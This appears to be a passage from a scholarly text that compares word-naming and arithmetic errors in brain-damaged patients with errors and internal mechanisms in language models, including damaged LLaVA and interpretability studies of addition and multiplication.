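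Even a perfect fit would not show what had gone wrong within a step. The sounds of "cat" may be too weak because little activation reaches them or because it fades too soon, a possibility Majerus and colleagues also raised about HS. Martin and Dell (2019), in *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, separated the two by making patients wait either one second or five before naming a picture. The longer wait should improve naming if activation arrives slowly and worsen it if activation fades quickly.

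Of the 27 patients whose scores left room for a change, three did significantly better after the longer delay and three did significantly worse. Only one or two such differences would be expected by chance. KC3 improved from 67% to 80%, while DS68 fell from 77% to 53%. DS68 therefore scored higher than KC3 at the shorter delay but lower at the longer one, which is hard to explain if the two patients differ only in the amount of the same damage.

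### The circularity problem

Errors such as "dog" or "cag" for "cat" originally suggested that speakers choose a word and then find its sounds. Dell built a network that works in these two steps, and its ability to reproduce the errors then served as evidence for the steps. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, call this reasoning circular. Lowering *s* produces wrong words and lowering *p* produces nonwords because Dell and his colleagues designed the network that way.

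The reasoning is less circular when the model predicts data that its designers did not use to fit it. *A case-series test of the interactive two-step model of lexical access* used 65 patients' naming errors to predict their errors in repeating words. Repeating a word requires the second step but not the first, so a patient with a low *s* and a high *p* should be much better at repeating words than at naming pictures. The patient in the table above named only 20% of the pictures correctly but repeated 97% of the words correctly, close to the 98% the model predicted.

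That prediction also used the patient's score for repeating invented words. Because the score was 78%, most theories would have predicted good repetition of real words. Ruml and colleagues found that predictions based on naming alone failed for 13 of 34 Italian patients.

The two weights also seem sensitive to damage in different parts of the brain. Dell and Schwartz's group compared *s* and *p* in 103 patients with the locations of their injuries. Low values of *p* went with damage in areas involved in movement and sensation, while low values of *s* went with damage in several other areas, including the front of the temporal lobe. The network's design did not guarantee this pattern. Tochadse, Halai and colleagues (2018) studied 53 patients in *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors* and found that *p* was closely related to errors of sound.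 But *s* was related to semantic errors, failures to answer and memory for spoken material, so it probably measures more than one process.

Naming times in healthy speakers provide evidence that does not depend on errors. Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990) measured how quickly people named pictures when a distracting word came just before, with or just after the picture. A word related in meaning slowed them down if it came 150 milliseconds before the picture. A word that sounded similar sped them up if it came at the same time as the picture or 150 milliseconds later. This suggests that meaning matters first and sound later, as expected if there are two steps. Schriefers and colleagues allowed that a network like Dell's, in which the steps influence each other, might produce the same timing if its connections had suitable strengths.

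### A model with no step for sounds

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the circularity by using LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model from 2024 that nobody had designed as a model of speech. To name a picture, LLaVA has to choose "cat" over "dog", but it never has to pronounce the word. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words in their normal spelling. Yang and colleagues reasoned that LLaVA has something like Dell's first step and nothing like his second. If they damaged it, its word-choice errors should occur on the same pictures as patients' errors, but its sound errors should not.

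In earlier fits, researchers had compared only how often each type of error occurs. Comparing results picture by picture is a much stricter test, like the one Wichmann and Geirhos recommend for object recognition.

Yang and colleagues damaged one of LLaVA's 40 layers at a time by multiplying each weight in between 10% and 100% of the layer's units by (1 + a random number). The random numbers were centred on zero, with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. They repeated every combination of settings 50 times, which produced about 37 million naming attempts. The human data came from 88 people with long-term aphasia after a stroke, who gave about 165,000 answers over 1,007 sessions of the Philadelphia Naming Test.

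They then sorted the answers into eight categories, with separate ones for nonwords that resemble the target and for *neologisms*, which are invented words that do not. For each category, they listed how often patients gave that kind of answer to each of the 175 pictures, made the same list for LLaVA, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the pictures rank in the same order on both lists, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

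| Type of answer | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | Match | 0.44 |
| No response | Left open | 0.42 |
| Mixed error | Match | 0.41 |
| Nonword | Left open | 0.35 |
| Semantic error | Match | 0.32 |
| Formal error | No match | 0.11 |
| Neologism | No match | 0.08 |

The first six correlations were statistically significant and the last two were not. Before any damage to LLaVA, the correlation for correct answers was only 0.13, so most of the resemblance appeared when the model began to fail. Yang and colleagues conclude that people choose a word and find its sounds in separate stages.

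### What does the missing match mean?

Nonwords are a problem for this conclusion. In Dell's model they come mainly from the second step, which LLaVA lacks, yet LLaVA and the patients tended to produce them on the same pictures. Yang and colleagues had made no prediction about nonwords, but now suggest that a picture whose meaning is weak or ambiguous leads to garbled answers in both, and that the phonological stage may have more than one part. But if LLaVA and the patients had not tended to produce nonwords on the same pictures, the result would have fitted the two-stage theory at least as well.

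They also write that nonwords arise in different ways in patients and in LLaVA, and match because the same pictures are hard for both. If shared difficulty can produce a correlation of 0.35 for nonwords, it could also explain much of the match for semantic and unrelated errors. For example, patients named the stethoscope correctly only 16% of the time and LLaVA 24%, but the patients' most common error was a nonword, while LLaVA's was a semantic error. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether each type of error still matches among pictures that are equally hard overall.

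The stage at which some errors arise is also uncertain. Formal errors can arise at either of Dell's steps. In *The evolution of word retrieval errors during semantic feature-based therapy*, Scimeca, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) use a scheme in which neologisms result from severe damage to meaning. Under that scheme, neologisms should have matched.

The two weak correlations might also be due to poor measurement. Yang and colleagues reply that formal errors were not especially rare, since they made up 6.3% of answers compared with 2.7% for semantic errors, which did match. They also show that LLaVA's results were almost identical in two halves of the 50 repetitions. They do not report the same check for each type of error in the patients, although unreliable patient data would lower the correlation just as much:

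observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of LLaVA's rates × reliability of patients' rates)

If the true correlation is 0.4 and LLaVA's rates are perfectly reliable, a reliability of 0.8 for the patients' rates would give an observed correlation of about 0.36. A reliability of 0.1 would give about 0.13, close to the result for formal errors. Patients gave about 945 answers to each picture, so a reliability as low as 0.1 seems unlikely. It could still be that low if a few patients made most of the formal errors and repeated the same ones from session to session.

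A significant correlation for one type of error and a nonsignificant one for another don't show that the two correlations differ. Crawford's tests for single patients require an unusually large gap between two scores for the same reason. The plausible range for the semantic error correlation, 0.17 to 0.46, overlaps with the range for formal errors, −0.04 to 0.26. When Yang and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 with damage to layer 19, but this was the highest of 40 results and is likely to be partly luck.

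LLaVA may also have learned something about how words sound. English spelling is fairly regular, so "cat" and "mat" look alike as well as sound alike, and a model can learn about pronunciation from rhymes and dictionaries in its training text. Yang and colleagues answer that overlapping spelling is no substitute for a system that assembles sounds, and they cite the fact that formal errors do not match as confirmation. But they also use LLaVA's lack of such a system to explain why those errors do not match, which brings back some of the circularity they wanted to avoid.

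The most serious problem is that the six matches depend on details of the procedure that have nothing to do with stages of speech. In the study's supplement, Yang and colleagues also tested four smaller models, using different software to run and damage them, and each matched in only one or two of the eight categories. The original LLaVA matched in only about that many when they ran it in the new software. Models damaged in this software hardly ever made semantic errors, and three of the four smaller ones gave unrelated words in about two-thirds of all their answers.

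LLaVA also shows how one system can produce several types of error. Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over its ten most likely next tokens, on a scale from 0 (one token dominates) to 1 (all ten are equally likely). The average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.65 for formal errors, 0.75 for nonwords and 0.83 for neologisms. The order was the same whether they damaged early, middle or late layers. The type of error seems to depend largely on how badly the damage disrupts LLaVA's choice of token, much as in the 1997 model with its single kind of overall damage, but the Italian patients' errors did not follow one such scale.

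Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on speech to a vision-language model. If they are right, the model's formal errors should then start to occur on the same pictures as patients' formal errors. The experiment would need a second model with an extra component of the same size, trained on scrambled pronunciations in which "cat" might be paired with the sound of "spoon". Without this comparison, any improvement might come from the extra size or training. Both models should run in the same software, and researchers should first check that two halves of the patient group make formal errors on the same pictures.

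If the match improved only with the real pronunciations, it would mean that formal errors depend on knowledge of sound, which few theorists would dispute. But a single process that settled on meaning and sound together would also need that knowledge, so the result would not show whether there are two steps. To test that, researchers could give the same knowledge of sound to two models, one that selects a word before its sounds and one that settles on both at once. They could fit both models to half of the patients and see which better predicts the errors the other half make on each picture.

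## What do arithmetic errors after brain damage show about how sums are stored and solved?

Patients who have trouble with arithmetic tend to give wrong answers that are related to the right one, much as a patient might call a cat a "dog". Asked for 7 × 8, they may say 48, which is the answer to 6 × 8, but they rarely say 59, which is not the answer to any problem in the times tables.

*Acquired dyscalculia*, also called acalculia, is a loss of skill with numbers after brain damage. Ardila and Rosselli (2019), in *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*, distinguish a primary form, in which patients lose numerical concepts, from secondary forms that result from another disorder, such as aphasia. Researchers have to separate these forms because someone who misreads digits or can't say number words will get sums wrong even if their arithmetic is intact.

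### What a sum requires

In 1969 Frank Benson and Martha Denckla described a man who, given the written problem 4 + 5, said "eight" and wrote 5, but picked 9 from a list of possible answers. He must have understood the problem and known the answer, and gone wrong only in producing it. In *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation* (1985), McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili used cases like this to argue that understanding numbers, producing them and calculating with them are separate abilities. They divided calculation into recognising signs such as +, remembering facts such as 7 × 8 = 56, and following procedures such as carrying and borrowing.

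Errors in producing numbers can follow a pattern. A man known as HY read 29 aloud as "forty-nine" and 17 as "thirteen". In 665 of his 720 wrong words, he replaced a word from "one" to "nine" with another from that range, a teen with another teen, or a multiple of ten with another multiple of ten. In *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, McCloskey (1992) concludes that speakers store number words in three sets, and that HY could still find the right set but not always the right word in it. HY might therefore have answered "forty-six" to 7 × 8 even if he had remembered that it is 56.

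The best evidence about stored facts therefore comes from patients who handle numbers well. In 1982 Elizabeth Warrington described DRC, a doctor with damage towards the back of the left side of his brain. He could read and write numbers, tell which of two was larger and make sensible estimates of quantities such as the average height of an English woman. But he was slow at even the simplest sums, and gave 13 as the answer to 5 + 7. He said he often knew roughly what the answer was, and that he could work it out by counting. He defined the four operations sensibly and did well on untimed tests. Warrington concluded that he still understood arithmetic but had lost ready access to its facts.

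McCloskey and colleagues' patient MW, who had a doctorate in social work, had the same problem with multiplication. When he could not remember 7 × 7, he subtracted 3 × 7 from 10 × 7. When he multiplied 443 by 92, he carried out every step in the right order but took 9 × 3 to be 24.

Other patients know the facts but not the procedures. Patient 1373, from a study of head injuries in the Vietnam War, knew his multiplication tables but failed to move the second row of a long multiplication one place to the left. DL, who had passed several accounting courses before his injury, carried too early. To multiply 73 by 5, he added the 1 from 15 to the 7 and then multiplied 8 by 5, which gives 405 instead of 365. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could no longer borrow and always took the smaller digit from the larger, as children often do. This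 method gives 221 for 823 − 644 instead of 179.

Patients MW and 1373 form a double dissociation between arithmetic facts and procedures. MW followed the correct procedure but used wrong products, while 1373 used correct products but repeated one specific procedural mistake. These errors make the dissociation more convincing than two low scores would.

### Wrong answers to 7 × 8

In *Dyscalculia*, Van Harskamp and Cipolotti (2005) sort wrong answers to multiplication problems into four types. An *operand* is one of the numbers being multiplied.

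| Answer to 7 × 8 | Type of error | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Operand error | 6 × 8, which shares the 8 |
| 54 | Table error | 6 × 9, which shares neither number |
| 15 | Operation error | 7 + 8 |
| 59 | Non-table error | None in the times tables |

Only 42 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are answers in the multiplication tables up to 10 × 10, so a patient who guessed or miscounted would often give a number outside the tables, such as 59 for 7 × 8. But 97 of MW's 106 errors were answers from the tables, so he seems to have retrieved real facts, but the wrong ones. About 90 of these errors were multiples of a number in the problem. The other seven or so, like 54 for 7 × 8, are harder to interpret, because a patient might give 54 because it is close to 56 and not because of any link to 7 or 8.

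MW also made mistakes when he only had to judge an answer, so his trouble was not in speaking. He accepted 49 for 7 × 8 and rejected 54 for 6 × 9.

Patients may add two numbers when asked to multiply them for at least two reasons. One patient could not understand written signs, so she answered 8 to 3 × 5 and 18 to 6 + 3, but she did well when someone read the problems to her. BRI, a former secretary with a disease affecting mainly the left frontal and temporal lobes, got 42 of 54 multiplications wrong, and 60% of her wrong answers were the sum of the two numbers. She could add and subtract fairly well, so she probably had not confused the signs in general. She may have fallen back on addition when she could not remember a product, or the sum may have come to mind first.

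An operand error is an answer that would be right if one number in the problem were different, such as answering 7 × 8 with 48, which is 6 × 8. These errors suggest that a problem brings several related facts to mind, which then compete. PS, a financial planner who had had a stroke, got 451 of 2,300 multiplications wrong. In 172 of her 182 operand errors, the number she seemed to have substituted was within two of the correct one. If she had substituted numbers at random, this would have happened at most half the time, because each number from 1 to 9 has at most four of the other eight within two of it. Healthy people's errors show the same pattern.

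Competition may also explain why large problems are harder. All 12 of the multiplications that BRI got right included a number smaller than 5. Large products are proportionally closer to the nearest wrong answers than small products are. For example, 48 (6 × 8) is 14% less than 56 (7 × 8), while 4 (2 × 2) is 33% less than 6 (2 × 3). But people also practise small problems more, which could produce the same effect without competition.

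Mark Ashcraft proposed an early model in which the store resembles a printed table that a person searches outwards from the smallest numbers. This explains why large problems take longer, but it explains why people confuse neighbouring facts only if the search sometimes stops in the wrong place. Robert Siegler proposed that children come to associate a problem with every answer they give to it, right or wrong. A child who works out 7 × 8 by adding eights and stops one too soon will strengthen the link to 48. In Jamie Campbell's model, a problem activates facts that share an operand or have an answer of similar size, and these interfere with one another.

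Both Siegler's model and Campbell's predict errors like those of PS, so we can't use her errors to choose between them. MW's scores are hard to explain with any model that relies only on size and similarity. He got 7 × 8 wrong 59% of the time, but 6 × 8 only 7% and 7 × 9 only 3%, although these problems are neighbours and have many of the same competitors. The damage must have affected some facts much more than others, so the facts are probably stored at least partly independently of one another.

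### One number code or three?

McCloskey and colleagues proposed that people convert every number into the same internal form before they calculate with it. This *abstract code* represents 5,030, for example, as five thousands and three tens, whether the person has read digits or heard words. If so, damage to stored facts should cause the same errors in every format.

Researchers tested this with PS by giving her multiplication problems as digits, as written words and as dots on strips of paper. Her error rates were 12%, 13% and 13%, and she tended to fail on the same problems each time.

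The theory also did well with RH, who had had surgery for a brain tumour. Researchers asked him to convert numbers between digits, spoken words, written words and dots, which made 12 tasks. In the abstract code theory, each task has one step to understand the number and another to produce it. If the steps fail independently, then:

chance of an error = *c* + *p* − *c* × *p*

Here *c* is the chance of misunderstanding the number and *p* is the chance of producing it wrongly. For reading digits aloud, the estimates were 0.031 and 0.224, which predict errors in 24.8% of trials. RH made errors in 25.5%. With eight such estimates, the equations fitted the scores on all 12 tasks. When the researchers shuffled the 12 scores among the tasks 500 times, the equations failed to fit 498 of the shuffled sets, so they do not fit just any set of scores.

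These results support a shared code but do not show that it represents quantity. McCloskey accepts that PS might have turned every problem into spoken words and remembered the answers in words too.

*Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) describes a rival theory, the triple code model, which has a visual code for strings of digits, a verbal code for number words, and a quantity code that works like positions on a line. People remember multiplication facts as phrases, much as they remember a rhyme. Schools rarely teach subtraction by rote, so people usually subtract by working with quantities.

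Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen found support for this in two patients in 1997. BOO had damage deep in the left hemisphere and lost facts such as 3 × 3, along with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers. She could still compare numbers and do simple additions and subtractions. MAR, who was left-handed, had damage in the right parietal lobe. He still knew facts such as 3 × 3, but got 75% of simple subtractions wrong, answering 7 for 6 − 3. He was also wrong 78% of the time when asked for the number halfway between two others, and once said 3 was halfway between 4 and 8. He had little trouble finding the midpoint between two letters or two days of the week.

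An abstract code easily explains BOO's case, because she could have lost the multiplication facts and kept everything else. MAR's case is harder to explain, because if people use quantity to retrieve every fact, damage to his sense of quantity should have ruined his multiplication too. A defender of the abstract code could reply that MAR's sense of quantity was largely intact, since he was wrong only 16% of the time when judging which of two numbers was larger, and that he had lost only the processes for subtracting and finding midpoints.

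Patients who can no longer read words provide stronger evidence against a single code. When shown pairs of two-digit numbers, two of these patients, GOD and SMA, misread about 90% of the pairs but always pointed to the larger number. They could also calculate perfectly when they heard a problem. On McCloskey's account, their understanding of digits and their production of spoken numbers both seem to have been intact, so they should have been able to read the numbers aloud.

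The calculation errors of patients who misread digits fit the triple-code model well. Such a patient might read 2 × 3 as "two times five" and answer "ten", which is correct for the misread problem. Another might read 3 − 1 as "nine minus one" but still answer "two", which is correct for the printed problem. Multiplication seems to have relied on the misread words, while subtraction seems to have bypassed them. Dehaene suggests that the undamaged right hemisphere recognised the digits and their quantities but could not name them.

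PS's results are compatible with the triple-code model if she converted digits and dots into words before recalling the product. They show that problems presented in different formats lead to the same stored facts, while the reading errors suggest that different operations use different codes.

### Does each operation have its own store?

McCloskey and colleagues noticed that patients could lose multiplication but keep addition and subtraction, and suggested that each operation might have its own store of facts. Separate stores could also explain BOO and MAR but, unlike the triple code, would not predict which other abilities should fail along with each operation.

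Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000), in *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, tested ATH, a woman with aphasia and a moderate form of deep dyslexia. She misread half of the numbers but compared 176 two-digit numbers with 55 without an error. They therefore expected her to find multiplication harder than subtraction. In written problems using the same pairs of digits, she got 17 of 36 multiplications wrong but one of 36 subtractions. To check whether the larger answers in multiplication explained the difference, they gave her subtractions with the same answers as the multiplications, and she again made one error.

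When ATH heard 9 − 1, she immediately traced an 8 with her finger, but had to count up from one to say "eight". She had evidently found the answer before the word. But the quantity code is supposed to be approximate, so it is unclear how it could give exact answers so reliably. Cohen and colleagues suggest that small quantities are distinct enough for this, but they did not time her and could not rule out some counting.

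Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Approximate quantities and exact number words*, compared BRI with LEC, a retired midwife with left parietal damage. They also tested how quickly people name the number of dots in a picture. People normally recognise up to three dots at a glance, an ability called *subitizing*, but count larger sets.

| | BRI | LEC | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication errors | 78% | 6% | 4% |
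| Subtraction errors | 17% | 19% | 2% |
| Addition errors | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Extra time per dot, up to three dots | 77 ms | 540 ms | 24 ms |
| Extra time per dot, larger sets | 1,196 ms | 838 ms | 291 ms |

Lemer and colleagues call the results for multiplication and subtraction a double dissociation, but the two patients hardly differed on subtraction, where BRI got 9 of 54 problems wrong and LEC got 10. Shallice's test compares patients with each other on each task. By that test, the results are not convincing evidence of a crossover and could be a resource artefact.

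The other tests are more informative. BRI was slow at counting, which requires number words, but close to normal at subitizing, while LEC seemed unable to subitize. They also differed when choosing which of two wrong answers was closer to the correct sum. With large numbers, BRI's error rate on this task was 5%, compared with 32.5% when she had to pick the exact answer. LEC at first refused to estimate. She then worked out each sum exactly before choosing, and took 1.4 seconds longer than when she only had to find the exact answer.

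LEC had trouble with subtraction, with estimating sums and with seeing how many dots there were. This combination favours the triple code, because if each operation had its own store, there would be no reason for these problems to occur together. LEC also had difficulty seeing a scene as a whole, which could explain her problem with dots but not why she could not estimate sums written in digits. However, her stroke may have damaged two neighbouring areas, one for subtraction and one for estimation, so the association does not prove that they share a quantity code.

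The triple code also rules out some patterns of loss. People can either remember a simple addition or work it out, so addition should survive if either verbal memory or quantity is intact. Cohen and colleagues predicted that nobody would lose addition alone, or keep addition while losing both multiplication and subtraction. Separate stores would allow both patterns. Van Harskamp and Cipolotti list these patients:

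| Patient | Multiplication | Subtraction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | Impaired | Spared | Impaired |
| SS | Spared | Impaired | Spared |
| JG | Spared | Impaired | Impaired |
| VP | Impaired | Spared | Spared |
| FS | Spared | Spared | Impaired |

The first four cases fit the triple-code model, provided that people differ in how they add. BB could have relied on memory for addition, and JG could have relied on a sense of quantity. LEC, who added perfectly, had practised arithmetic a great deal since childhood and may have known the answers by heart.

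FS, whom van Harskamp and Cipolotti described in 2001, has the pattern that Cohen and colleagues had said should never occur. Differences in how people add can't explain it, because both methods FS might have used were apparently intact. This is the best evidence for a separate store of addition facts, but its strength also depends on the types of error FS made. If FS answered 9 to 3 + 3, the problem may have been choosing the operation rather than remembering the sum.

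Addition could also be impaired on its own for a reason that neither theory includes. Some patients with damage to the right side of the brain neglect the left side of space. These patients made more errors than others in subtracting large numbers but could still add them, and a patient who neglected the right side showed the opposite pattern. One explanation is that people shift their attention left along a mental number line to subtract and right to add. If so, addition and subtraction can form a double dissociation even if neither has its own store.

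## Do the arithmetic errors of language models reveal how they calculate?

Language models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, yet many of them make mistakes in long addition when they have to answer immediately. They do much better when they can write out the steps or run a short program, so these errors are a poor measure of mathematical ability. Researchers study the errors because they can then look inside the network and check whether it calculates the way the errors suggest.

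### Missed carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All six became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Some, such as GPT-5, can reason before they reply, so not every error came from a single step.

Two kinds of mistake explained 88% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those from GPT-5 and 92% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways by a few places. In a *close carry* error, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10.

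Misalignments seem to reflect how a model reads numbers. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned digits by three places, and the Gemini models by one. These errors suggest which units a model lines up but not how it adds them, much as slips of the tongue suggest which units a speaker plans.

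Close carry errors seem to strike each risky column independently. If a model gets a close carry wrong with probability *p*, and a sum contains *n* of them, then:

chance of a correct sum = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model gets 2% of close carries wrong, it will get a sum with ten of them right 82% of the time and a sum with twenty right 67% of the time. Longer sums contain more close carries, so accuracy falls with length even if the model handles each column equally well.

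Models have trouble with carries partly because they write from left to right, while the school method works from right to left. To answer 147 + 255, a model has to write the 4 of 402 first. The tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposed that models look only one digit ahead and guess when that digit does not determine whether there is a carry. The researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 sums. The models had trouble with the first digit mainly in the two sets where the tens added up to 9. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the coming digits from the models' activity just before they wrote the first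 one. The classifiers identified the units digit at most 24% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the models had little information about a carry from the units.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model with this limit should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they observed. But their calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. If the digits are random, ten of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, and the prediction drops to 95%. Three of the four observed scores are higher than this, so the models may do somewhat better than guessing. The five sets of sums are stronger evidence than the overall match.

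Here the errors did point towards the mechanism. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) had already reported that small networks failed almost only on sums with at least two carries in a row, and that the wrong digits were mostly the first two. But a model that added each column imprecisely would also confuse 9 with 10. Unlike a model that looks one digit ahead, it should then fail on a column such as 4 + 6 with nothing carried into it. Bie and colleagues counted both kinds of column together, so their totals cannot separate the two explanations.

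### Two paths to 95

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer in one word. They trained a second network to redescribe the model's activity as *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then worked out which features influenced which others, and found two main paths:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
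|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | About 36 and about 59 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Middle step | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 + 9 |
| Result | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone.

The 6 + 9 feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

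They also suppressed parts of each path. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path largely intact.

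Errors could not have revealed these paths, since Haiku gets this sum right. Asking the model did not reveal them either. Its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools. It probably learned to give such explanations from text in which people explain their sums, and learned to add separately. Marshall and Newcombe used GR's comments on his misreadings as evidence, but a model's comments on its arithmetic deserve much less trust.

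A model with these two paths could make an error that looks like a forgotten carry even though it never carries. If the rough path gave 88 instead of 92, the model would answer 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is ten too low.

### Wrong by exactly ten

An older model, GPT-J, often makes errors of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too small and 27.9% were ten too large.

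If GPT-J were failing to carry, answers that were ten too small should have been especially common when the units added up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference between problems that required a carry and those that didn't. They had roughly a thousand or more wrong answers to examine, so they would probably have detected a strong link.

Kantamneni and Tegmark had a better explanation because they had already studied how GPT-J represents numbers. The model's activity represents each number as a position on a line and on four circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the combined shape a helix. On the circle for 10, the numbers 5, 15 and 95 share one position, so the position on that circle gives the last digit. Adding works like turning the hand of a clock. To add 6 and 9, the hand moves six tenths of a turn and then nine tenths,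 which brings it to 5, the last digit of 15.

To check that GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a different sum and replaced its activity for the first number with the helix position of the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 points when they inserted the real activity. They also showed that a line alone, even one that fitted the numbers almost perfectly, gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums below 100, because small inaccuracies were enough to shift the answer to a neighbouring number. They could not determine exactly how the model combines two helices into a third.

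GPT-J's last layers turn the result into a score for every possible answer, and these scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so 85 and 105 also get high scores when the right answer is 95. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, perhaps because small numbers are more common in text. This would explain why answers ten too small outnumber answers ten too large. The explanation fits the errors well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test whether removing the preference for small numbers changes the errors.

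### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including GPT-J, and concluded that the models follow no single method. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator together, and feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of these blocks were enough for most of the model's performance.

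Nikankin and colleagues found that 91% of the most important units followed a recognisable rule. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even or the answer has a particular last digit. Each unit adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model outputs 158 because it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

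Setting all the units for one rule to zero lowered accuracy on sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy on the affected sums did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Later layers may also have compensated for the missing units, an effect called self-repair.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more relevant units on average, but those units gave the right answer slightly less support in total. This suggests that the model did not fail because it had too few rules for a sum. No one could have told from the wrong answers alone whether a rule was missing or weak.

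The clock and the bag of rules overlap. A unit that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a rule, but it could also be responding to a position on the circle for 10. The overlap is only partial, because Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and these do not correspond to any of the circles. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) states that a unified account of how models do arithmetic is still missing. Errors are unlikely to distinguish the two accounts, because on both of them the most likely wrong answers share the right answer's last digit or are close to it in size.

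Error rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right when Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and told the model to output just a number.

### Right at both ends, wrong in the middle

Long multiplication produces a different pattern. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer language model to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without writing any steps. It got only about 1% of the answers completely right, but 81% of the individual digits. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the hundreds digit, but never mastered the four digits between the first and the hundreds.

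The product 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965 shows why the middle digits are harder. The last digit requires only 1 × 5, and the first follows from the rough size, since 8,000 × 5,000 is 40 million. But the thousands digit requires adding four products (1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5), which make 48, and then a carry of 1 that depends on six more products. The total is 49, so the digit is 9.

The network might have made these errors because, like Haiku, it had one path for rough size and another for the last digits. It might also have been too small to handle the middle digits. A network with 12 layers did no better, which seems to support the view that such networks cannot learn the task.

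Bai and colleagues showed that the two-layer network was large enough to solve the problems by training another of the same size on examples with the working written out, and gradually removing the working until only the question and answer remained. The new network got every test problem right. In its first layer, attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products, and the second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. In the network that failed, changing a digit of the question often had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer that depended on it.

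Bai and colleagues then trained a third network without written working, but with the extra task of predicting the running total for each column. It reached 99% accuracy. Ordinary training had therefore stalled after teaching the easy digits, and a hint about the missing step was enough for it to succeed. The failing network was more like a child who had never learned the method than a patient who had lost it. Size may still help eventually, since they mention a model with two billion connection strengths that reached 95% after ordinary training.

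*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation that networks have trouble connecting distant digits. It argues that the digits are distant only because we write numbers in a row. If the pairs of digits are arranged in a grid, long multiplication needs only steps between neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. However, the grid brings together digits that a language model has to find. Both explanations could be right about a model that reads numbers in a row.

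### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from a model and leave its general skills. They estimated how much a small change to each part of the connection strengths would affect the model's predictions, averaged over many texts. The average effect is large for parts that support a general skill, because many texts use them, and small for parts used to recite one memorised passage. They removed the parts with small average effects from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public.

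| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

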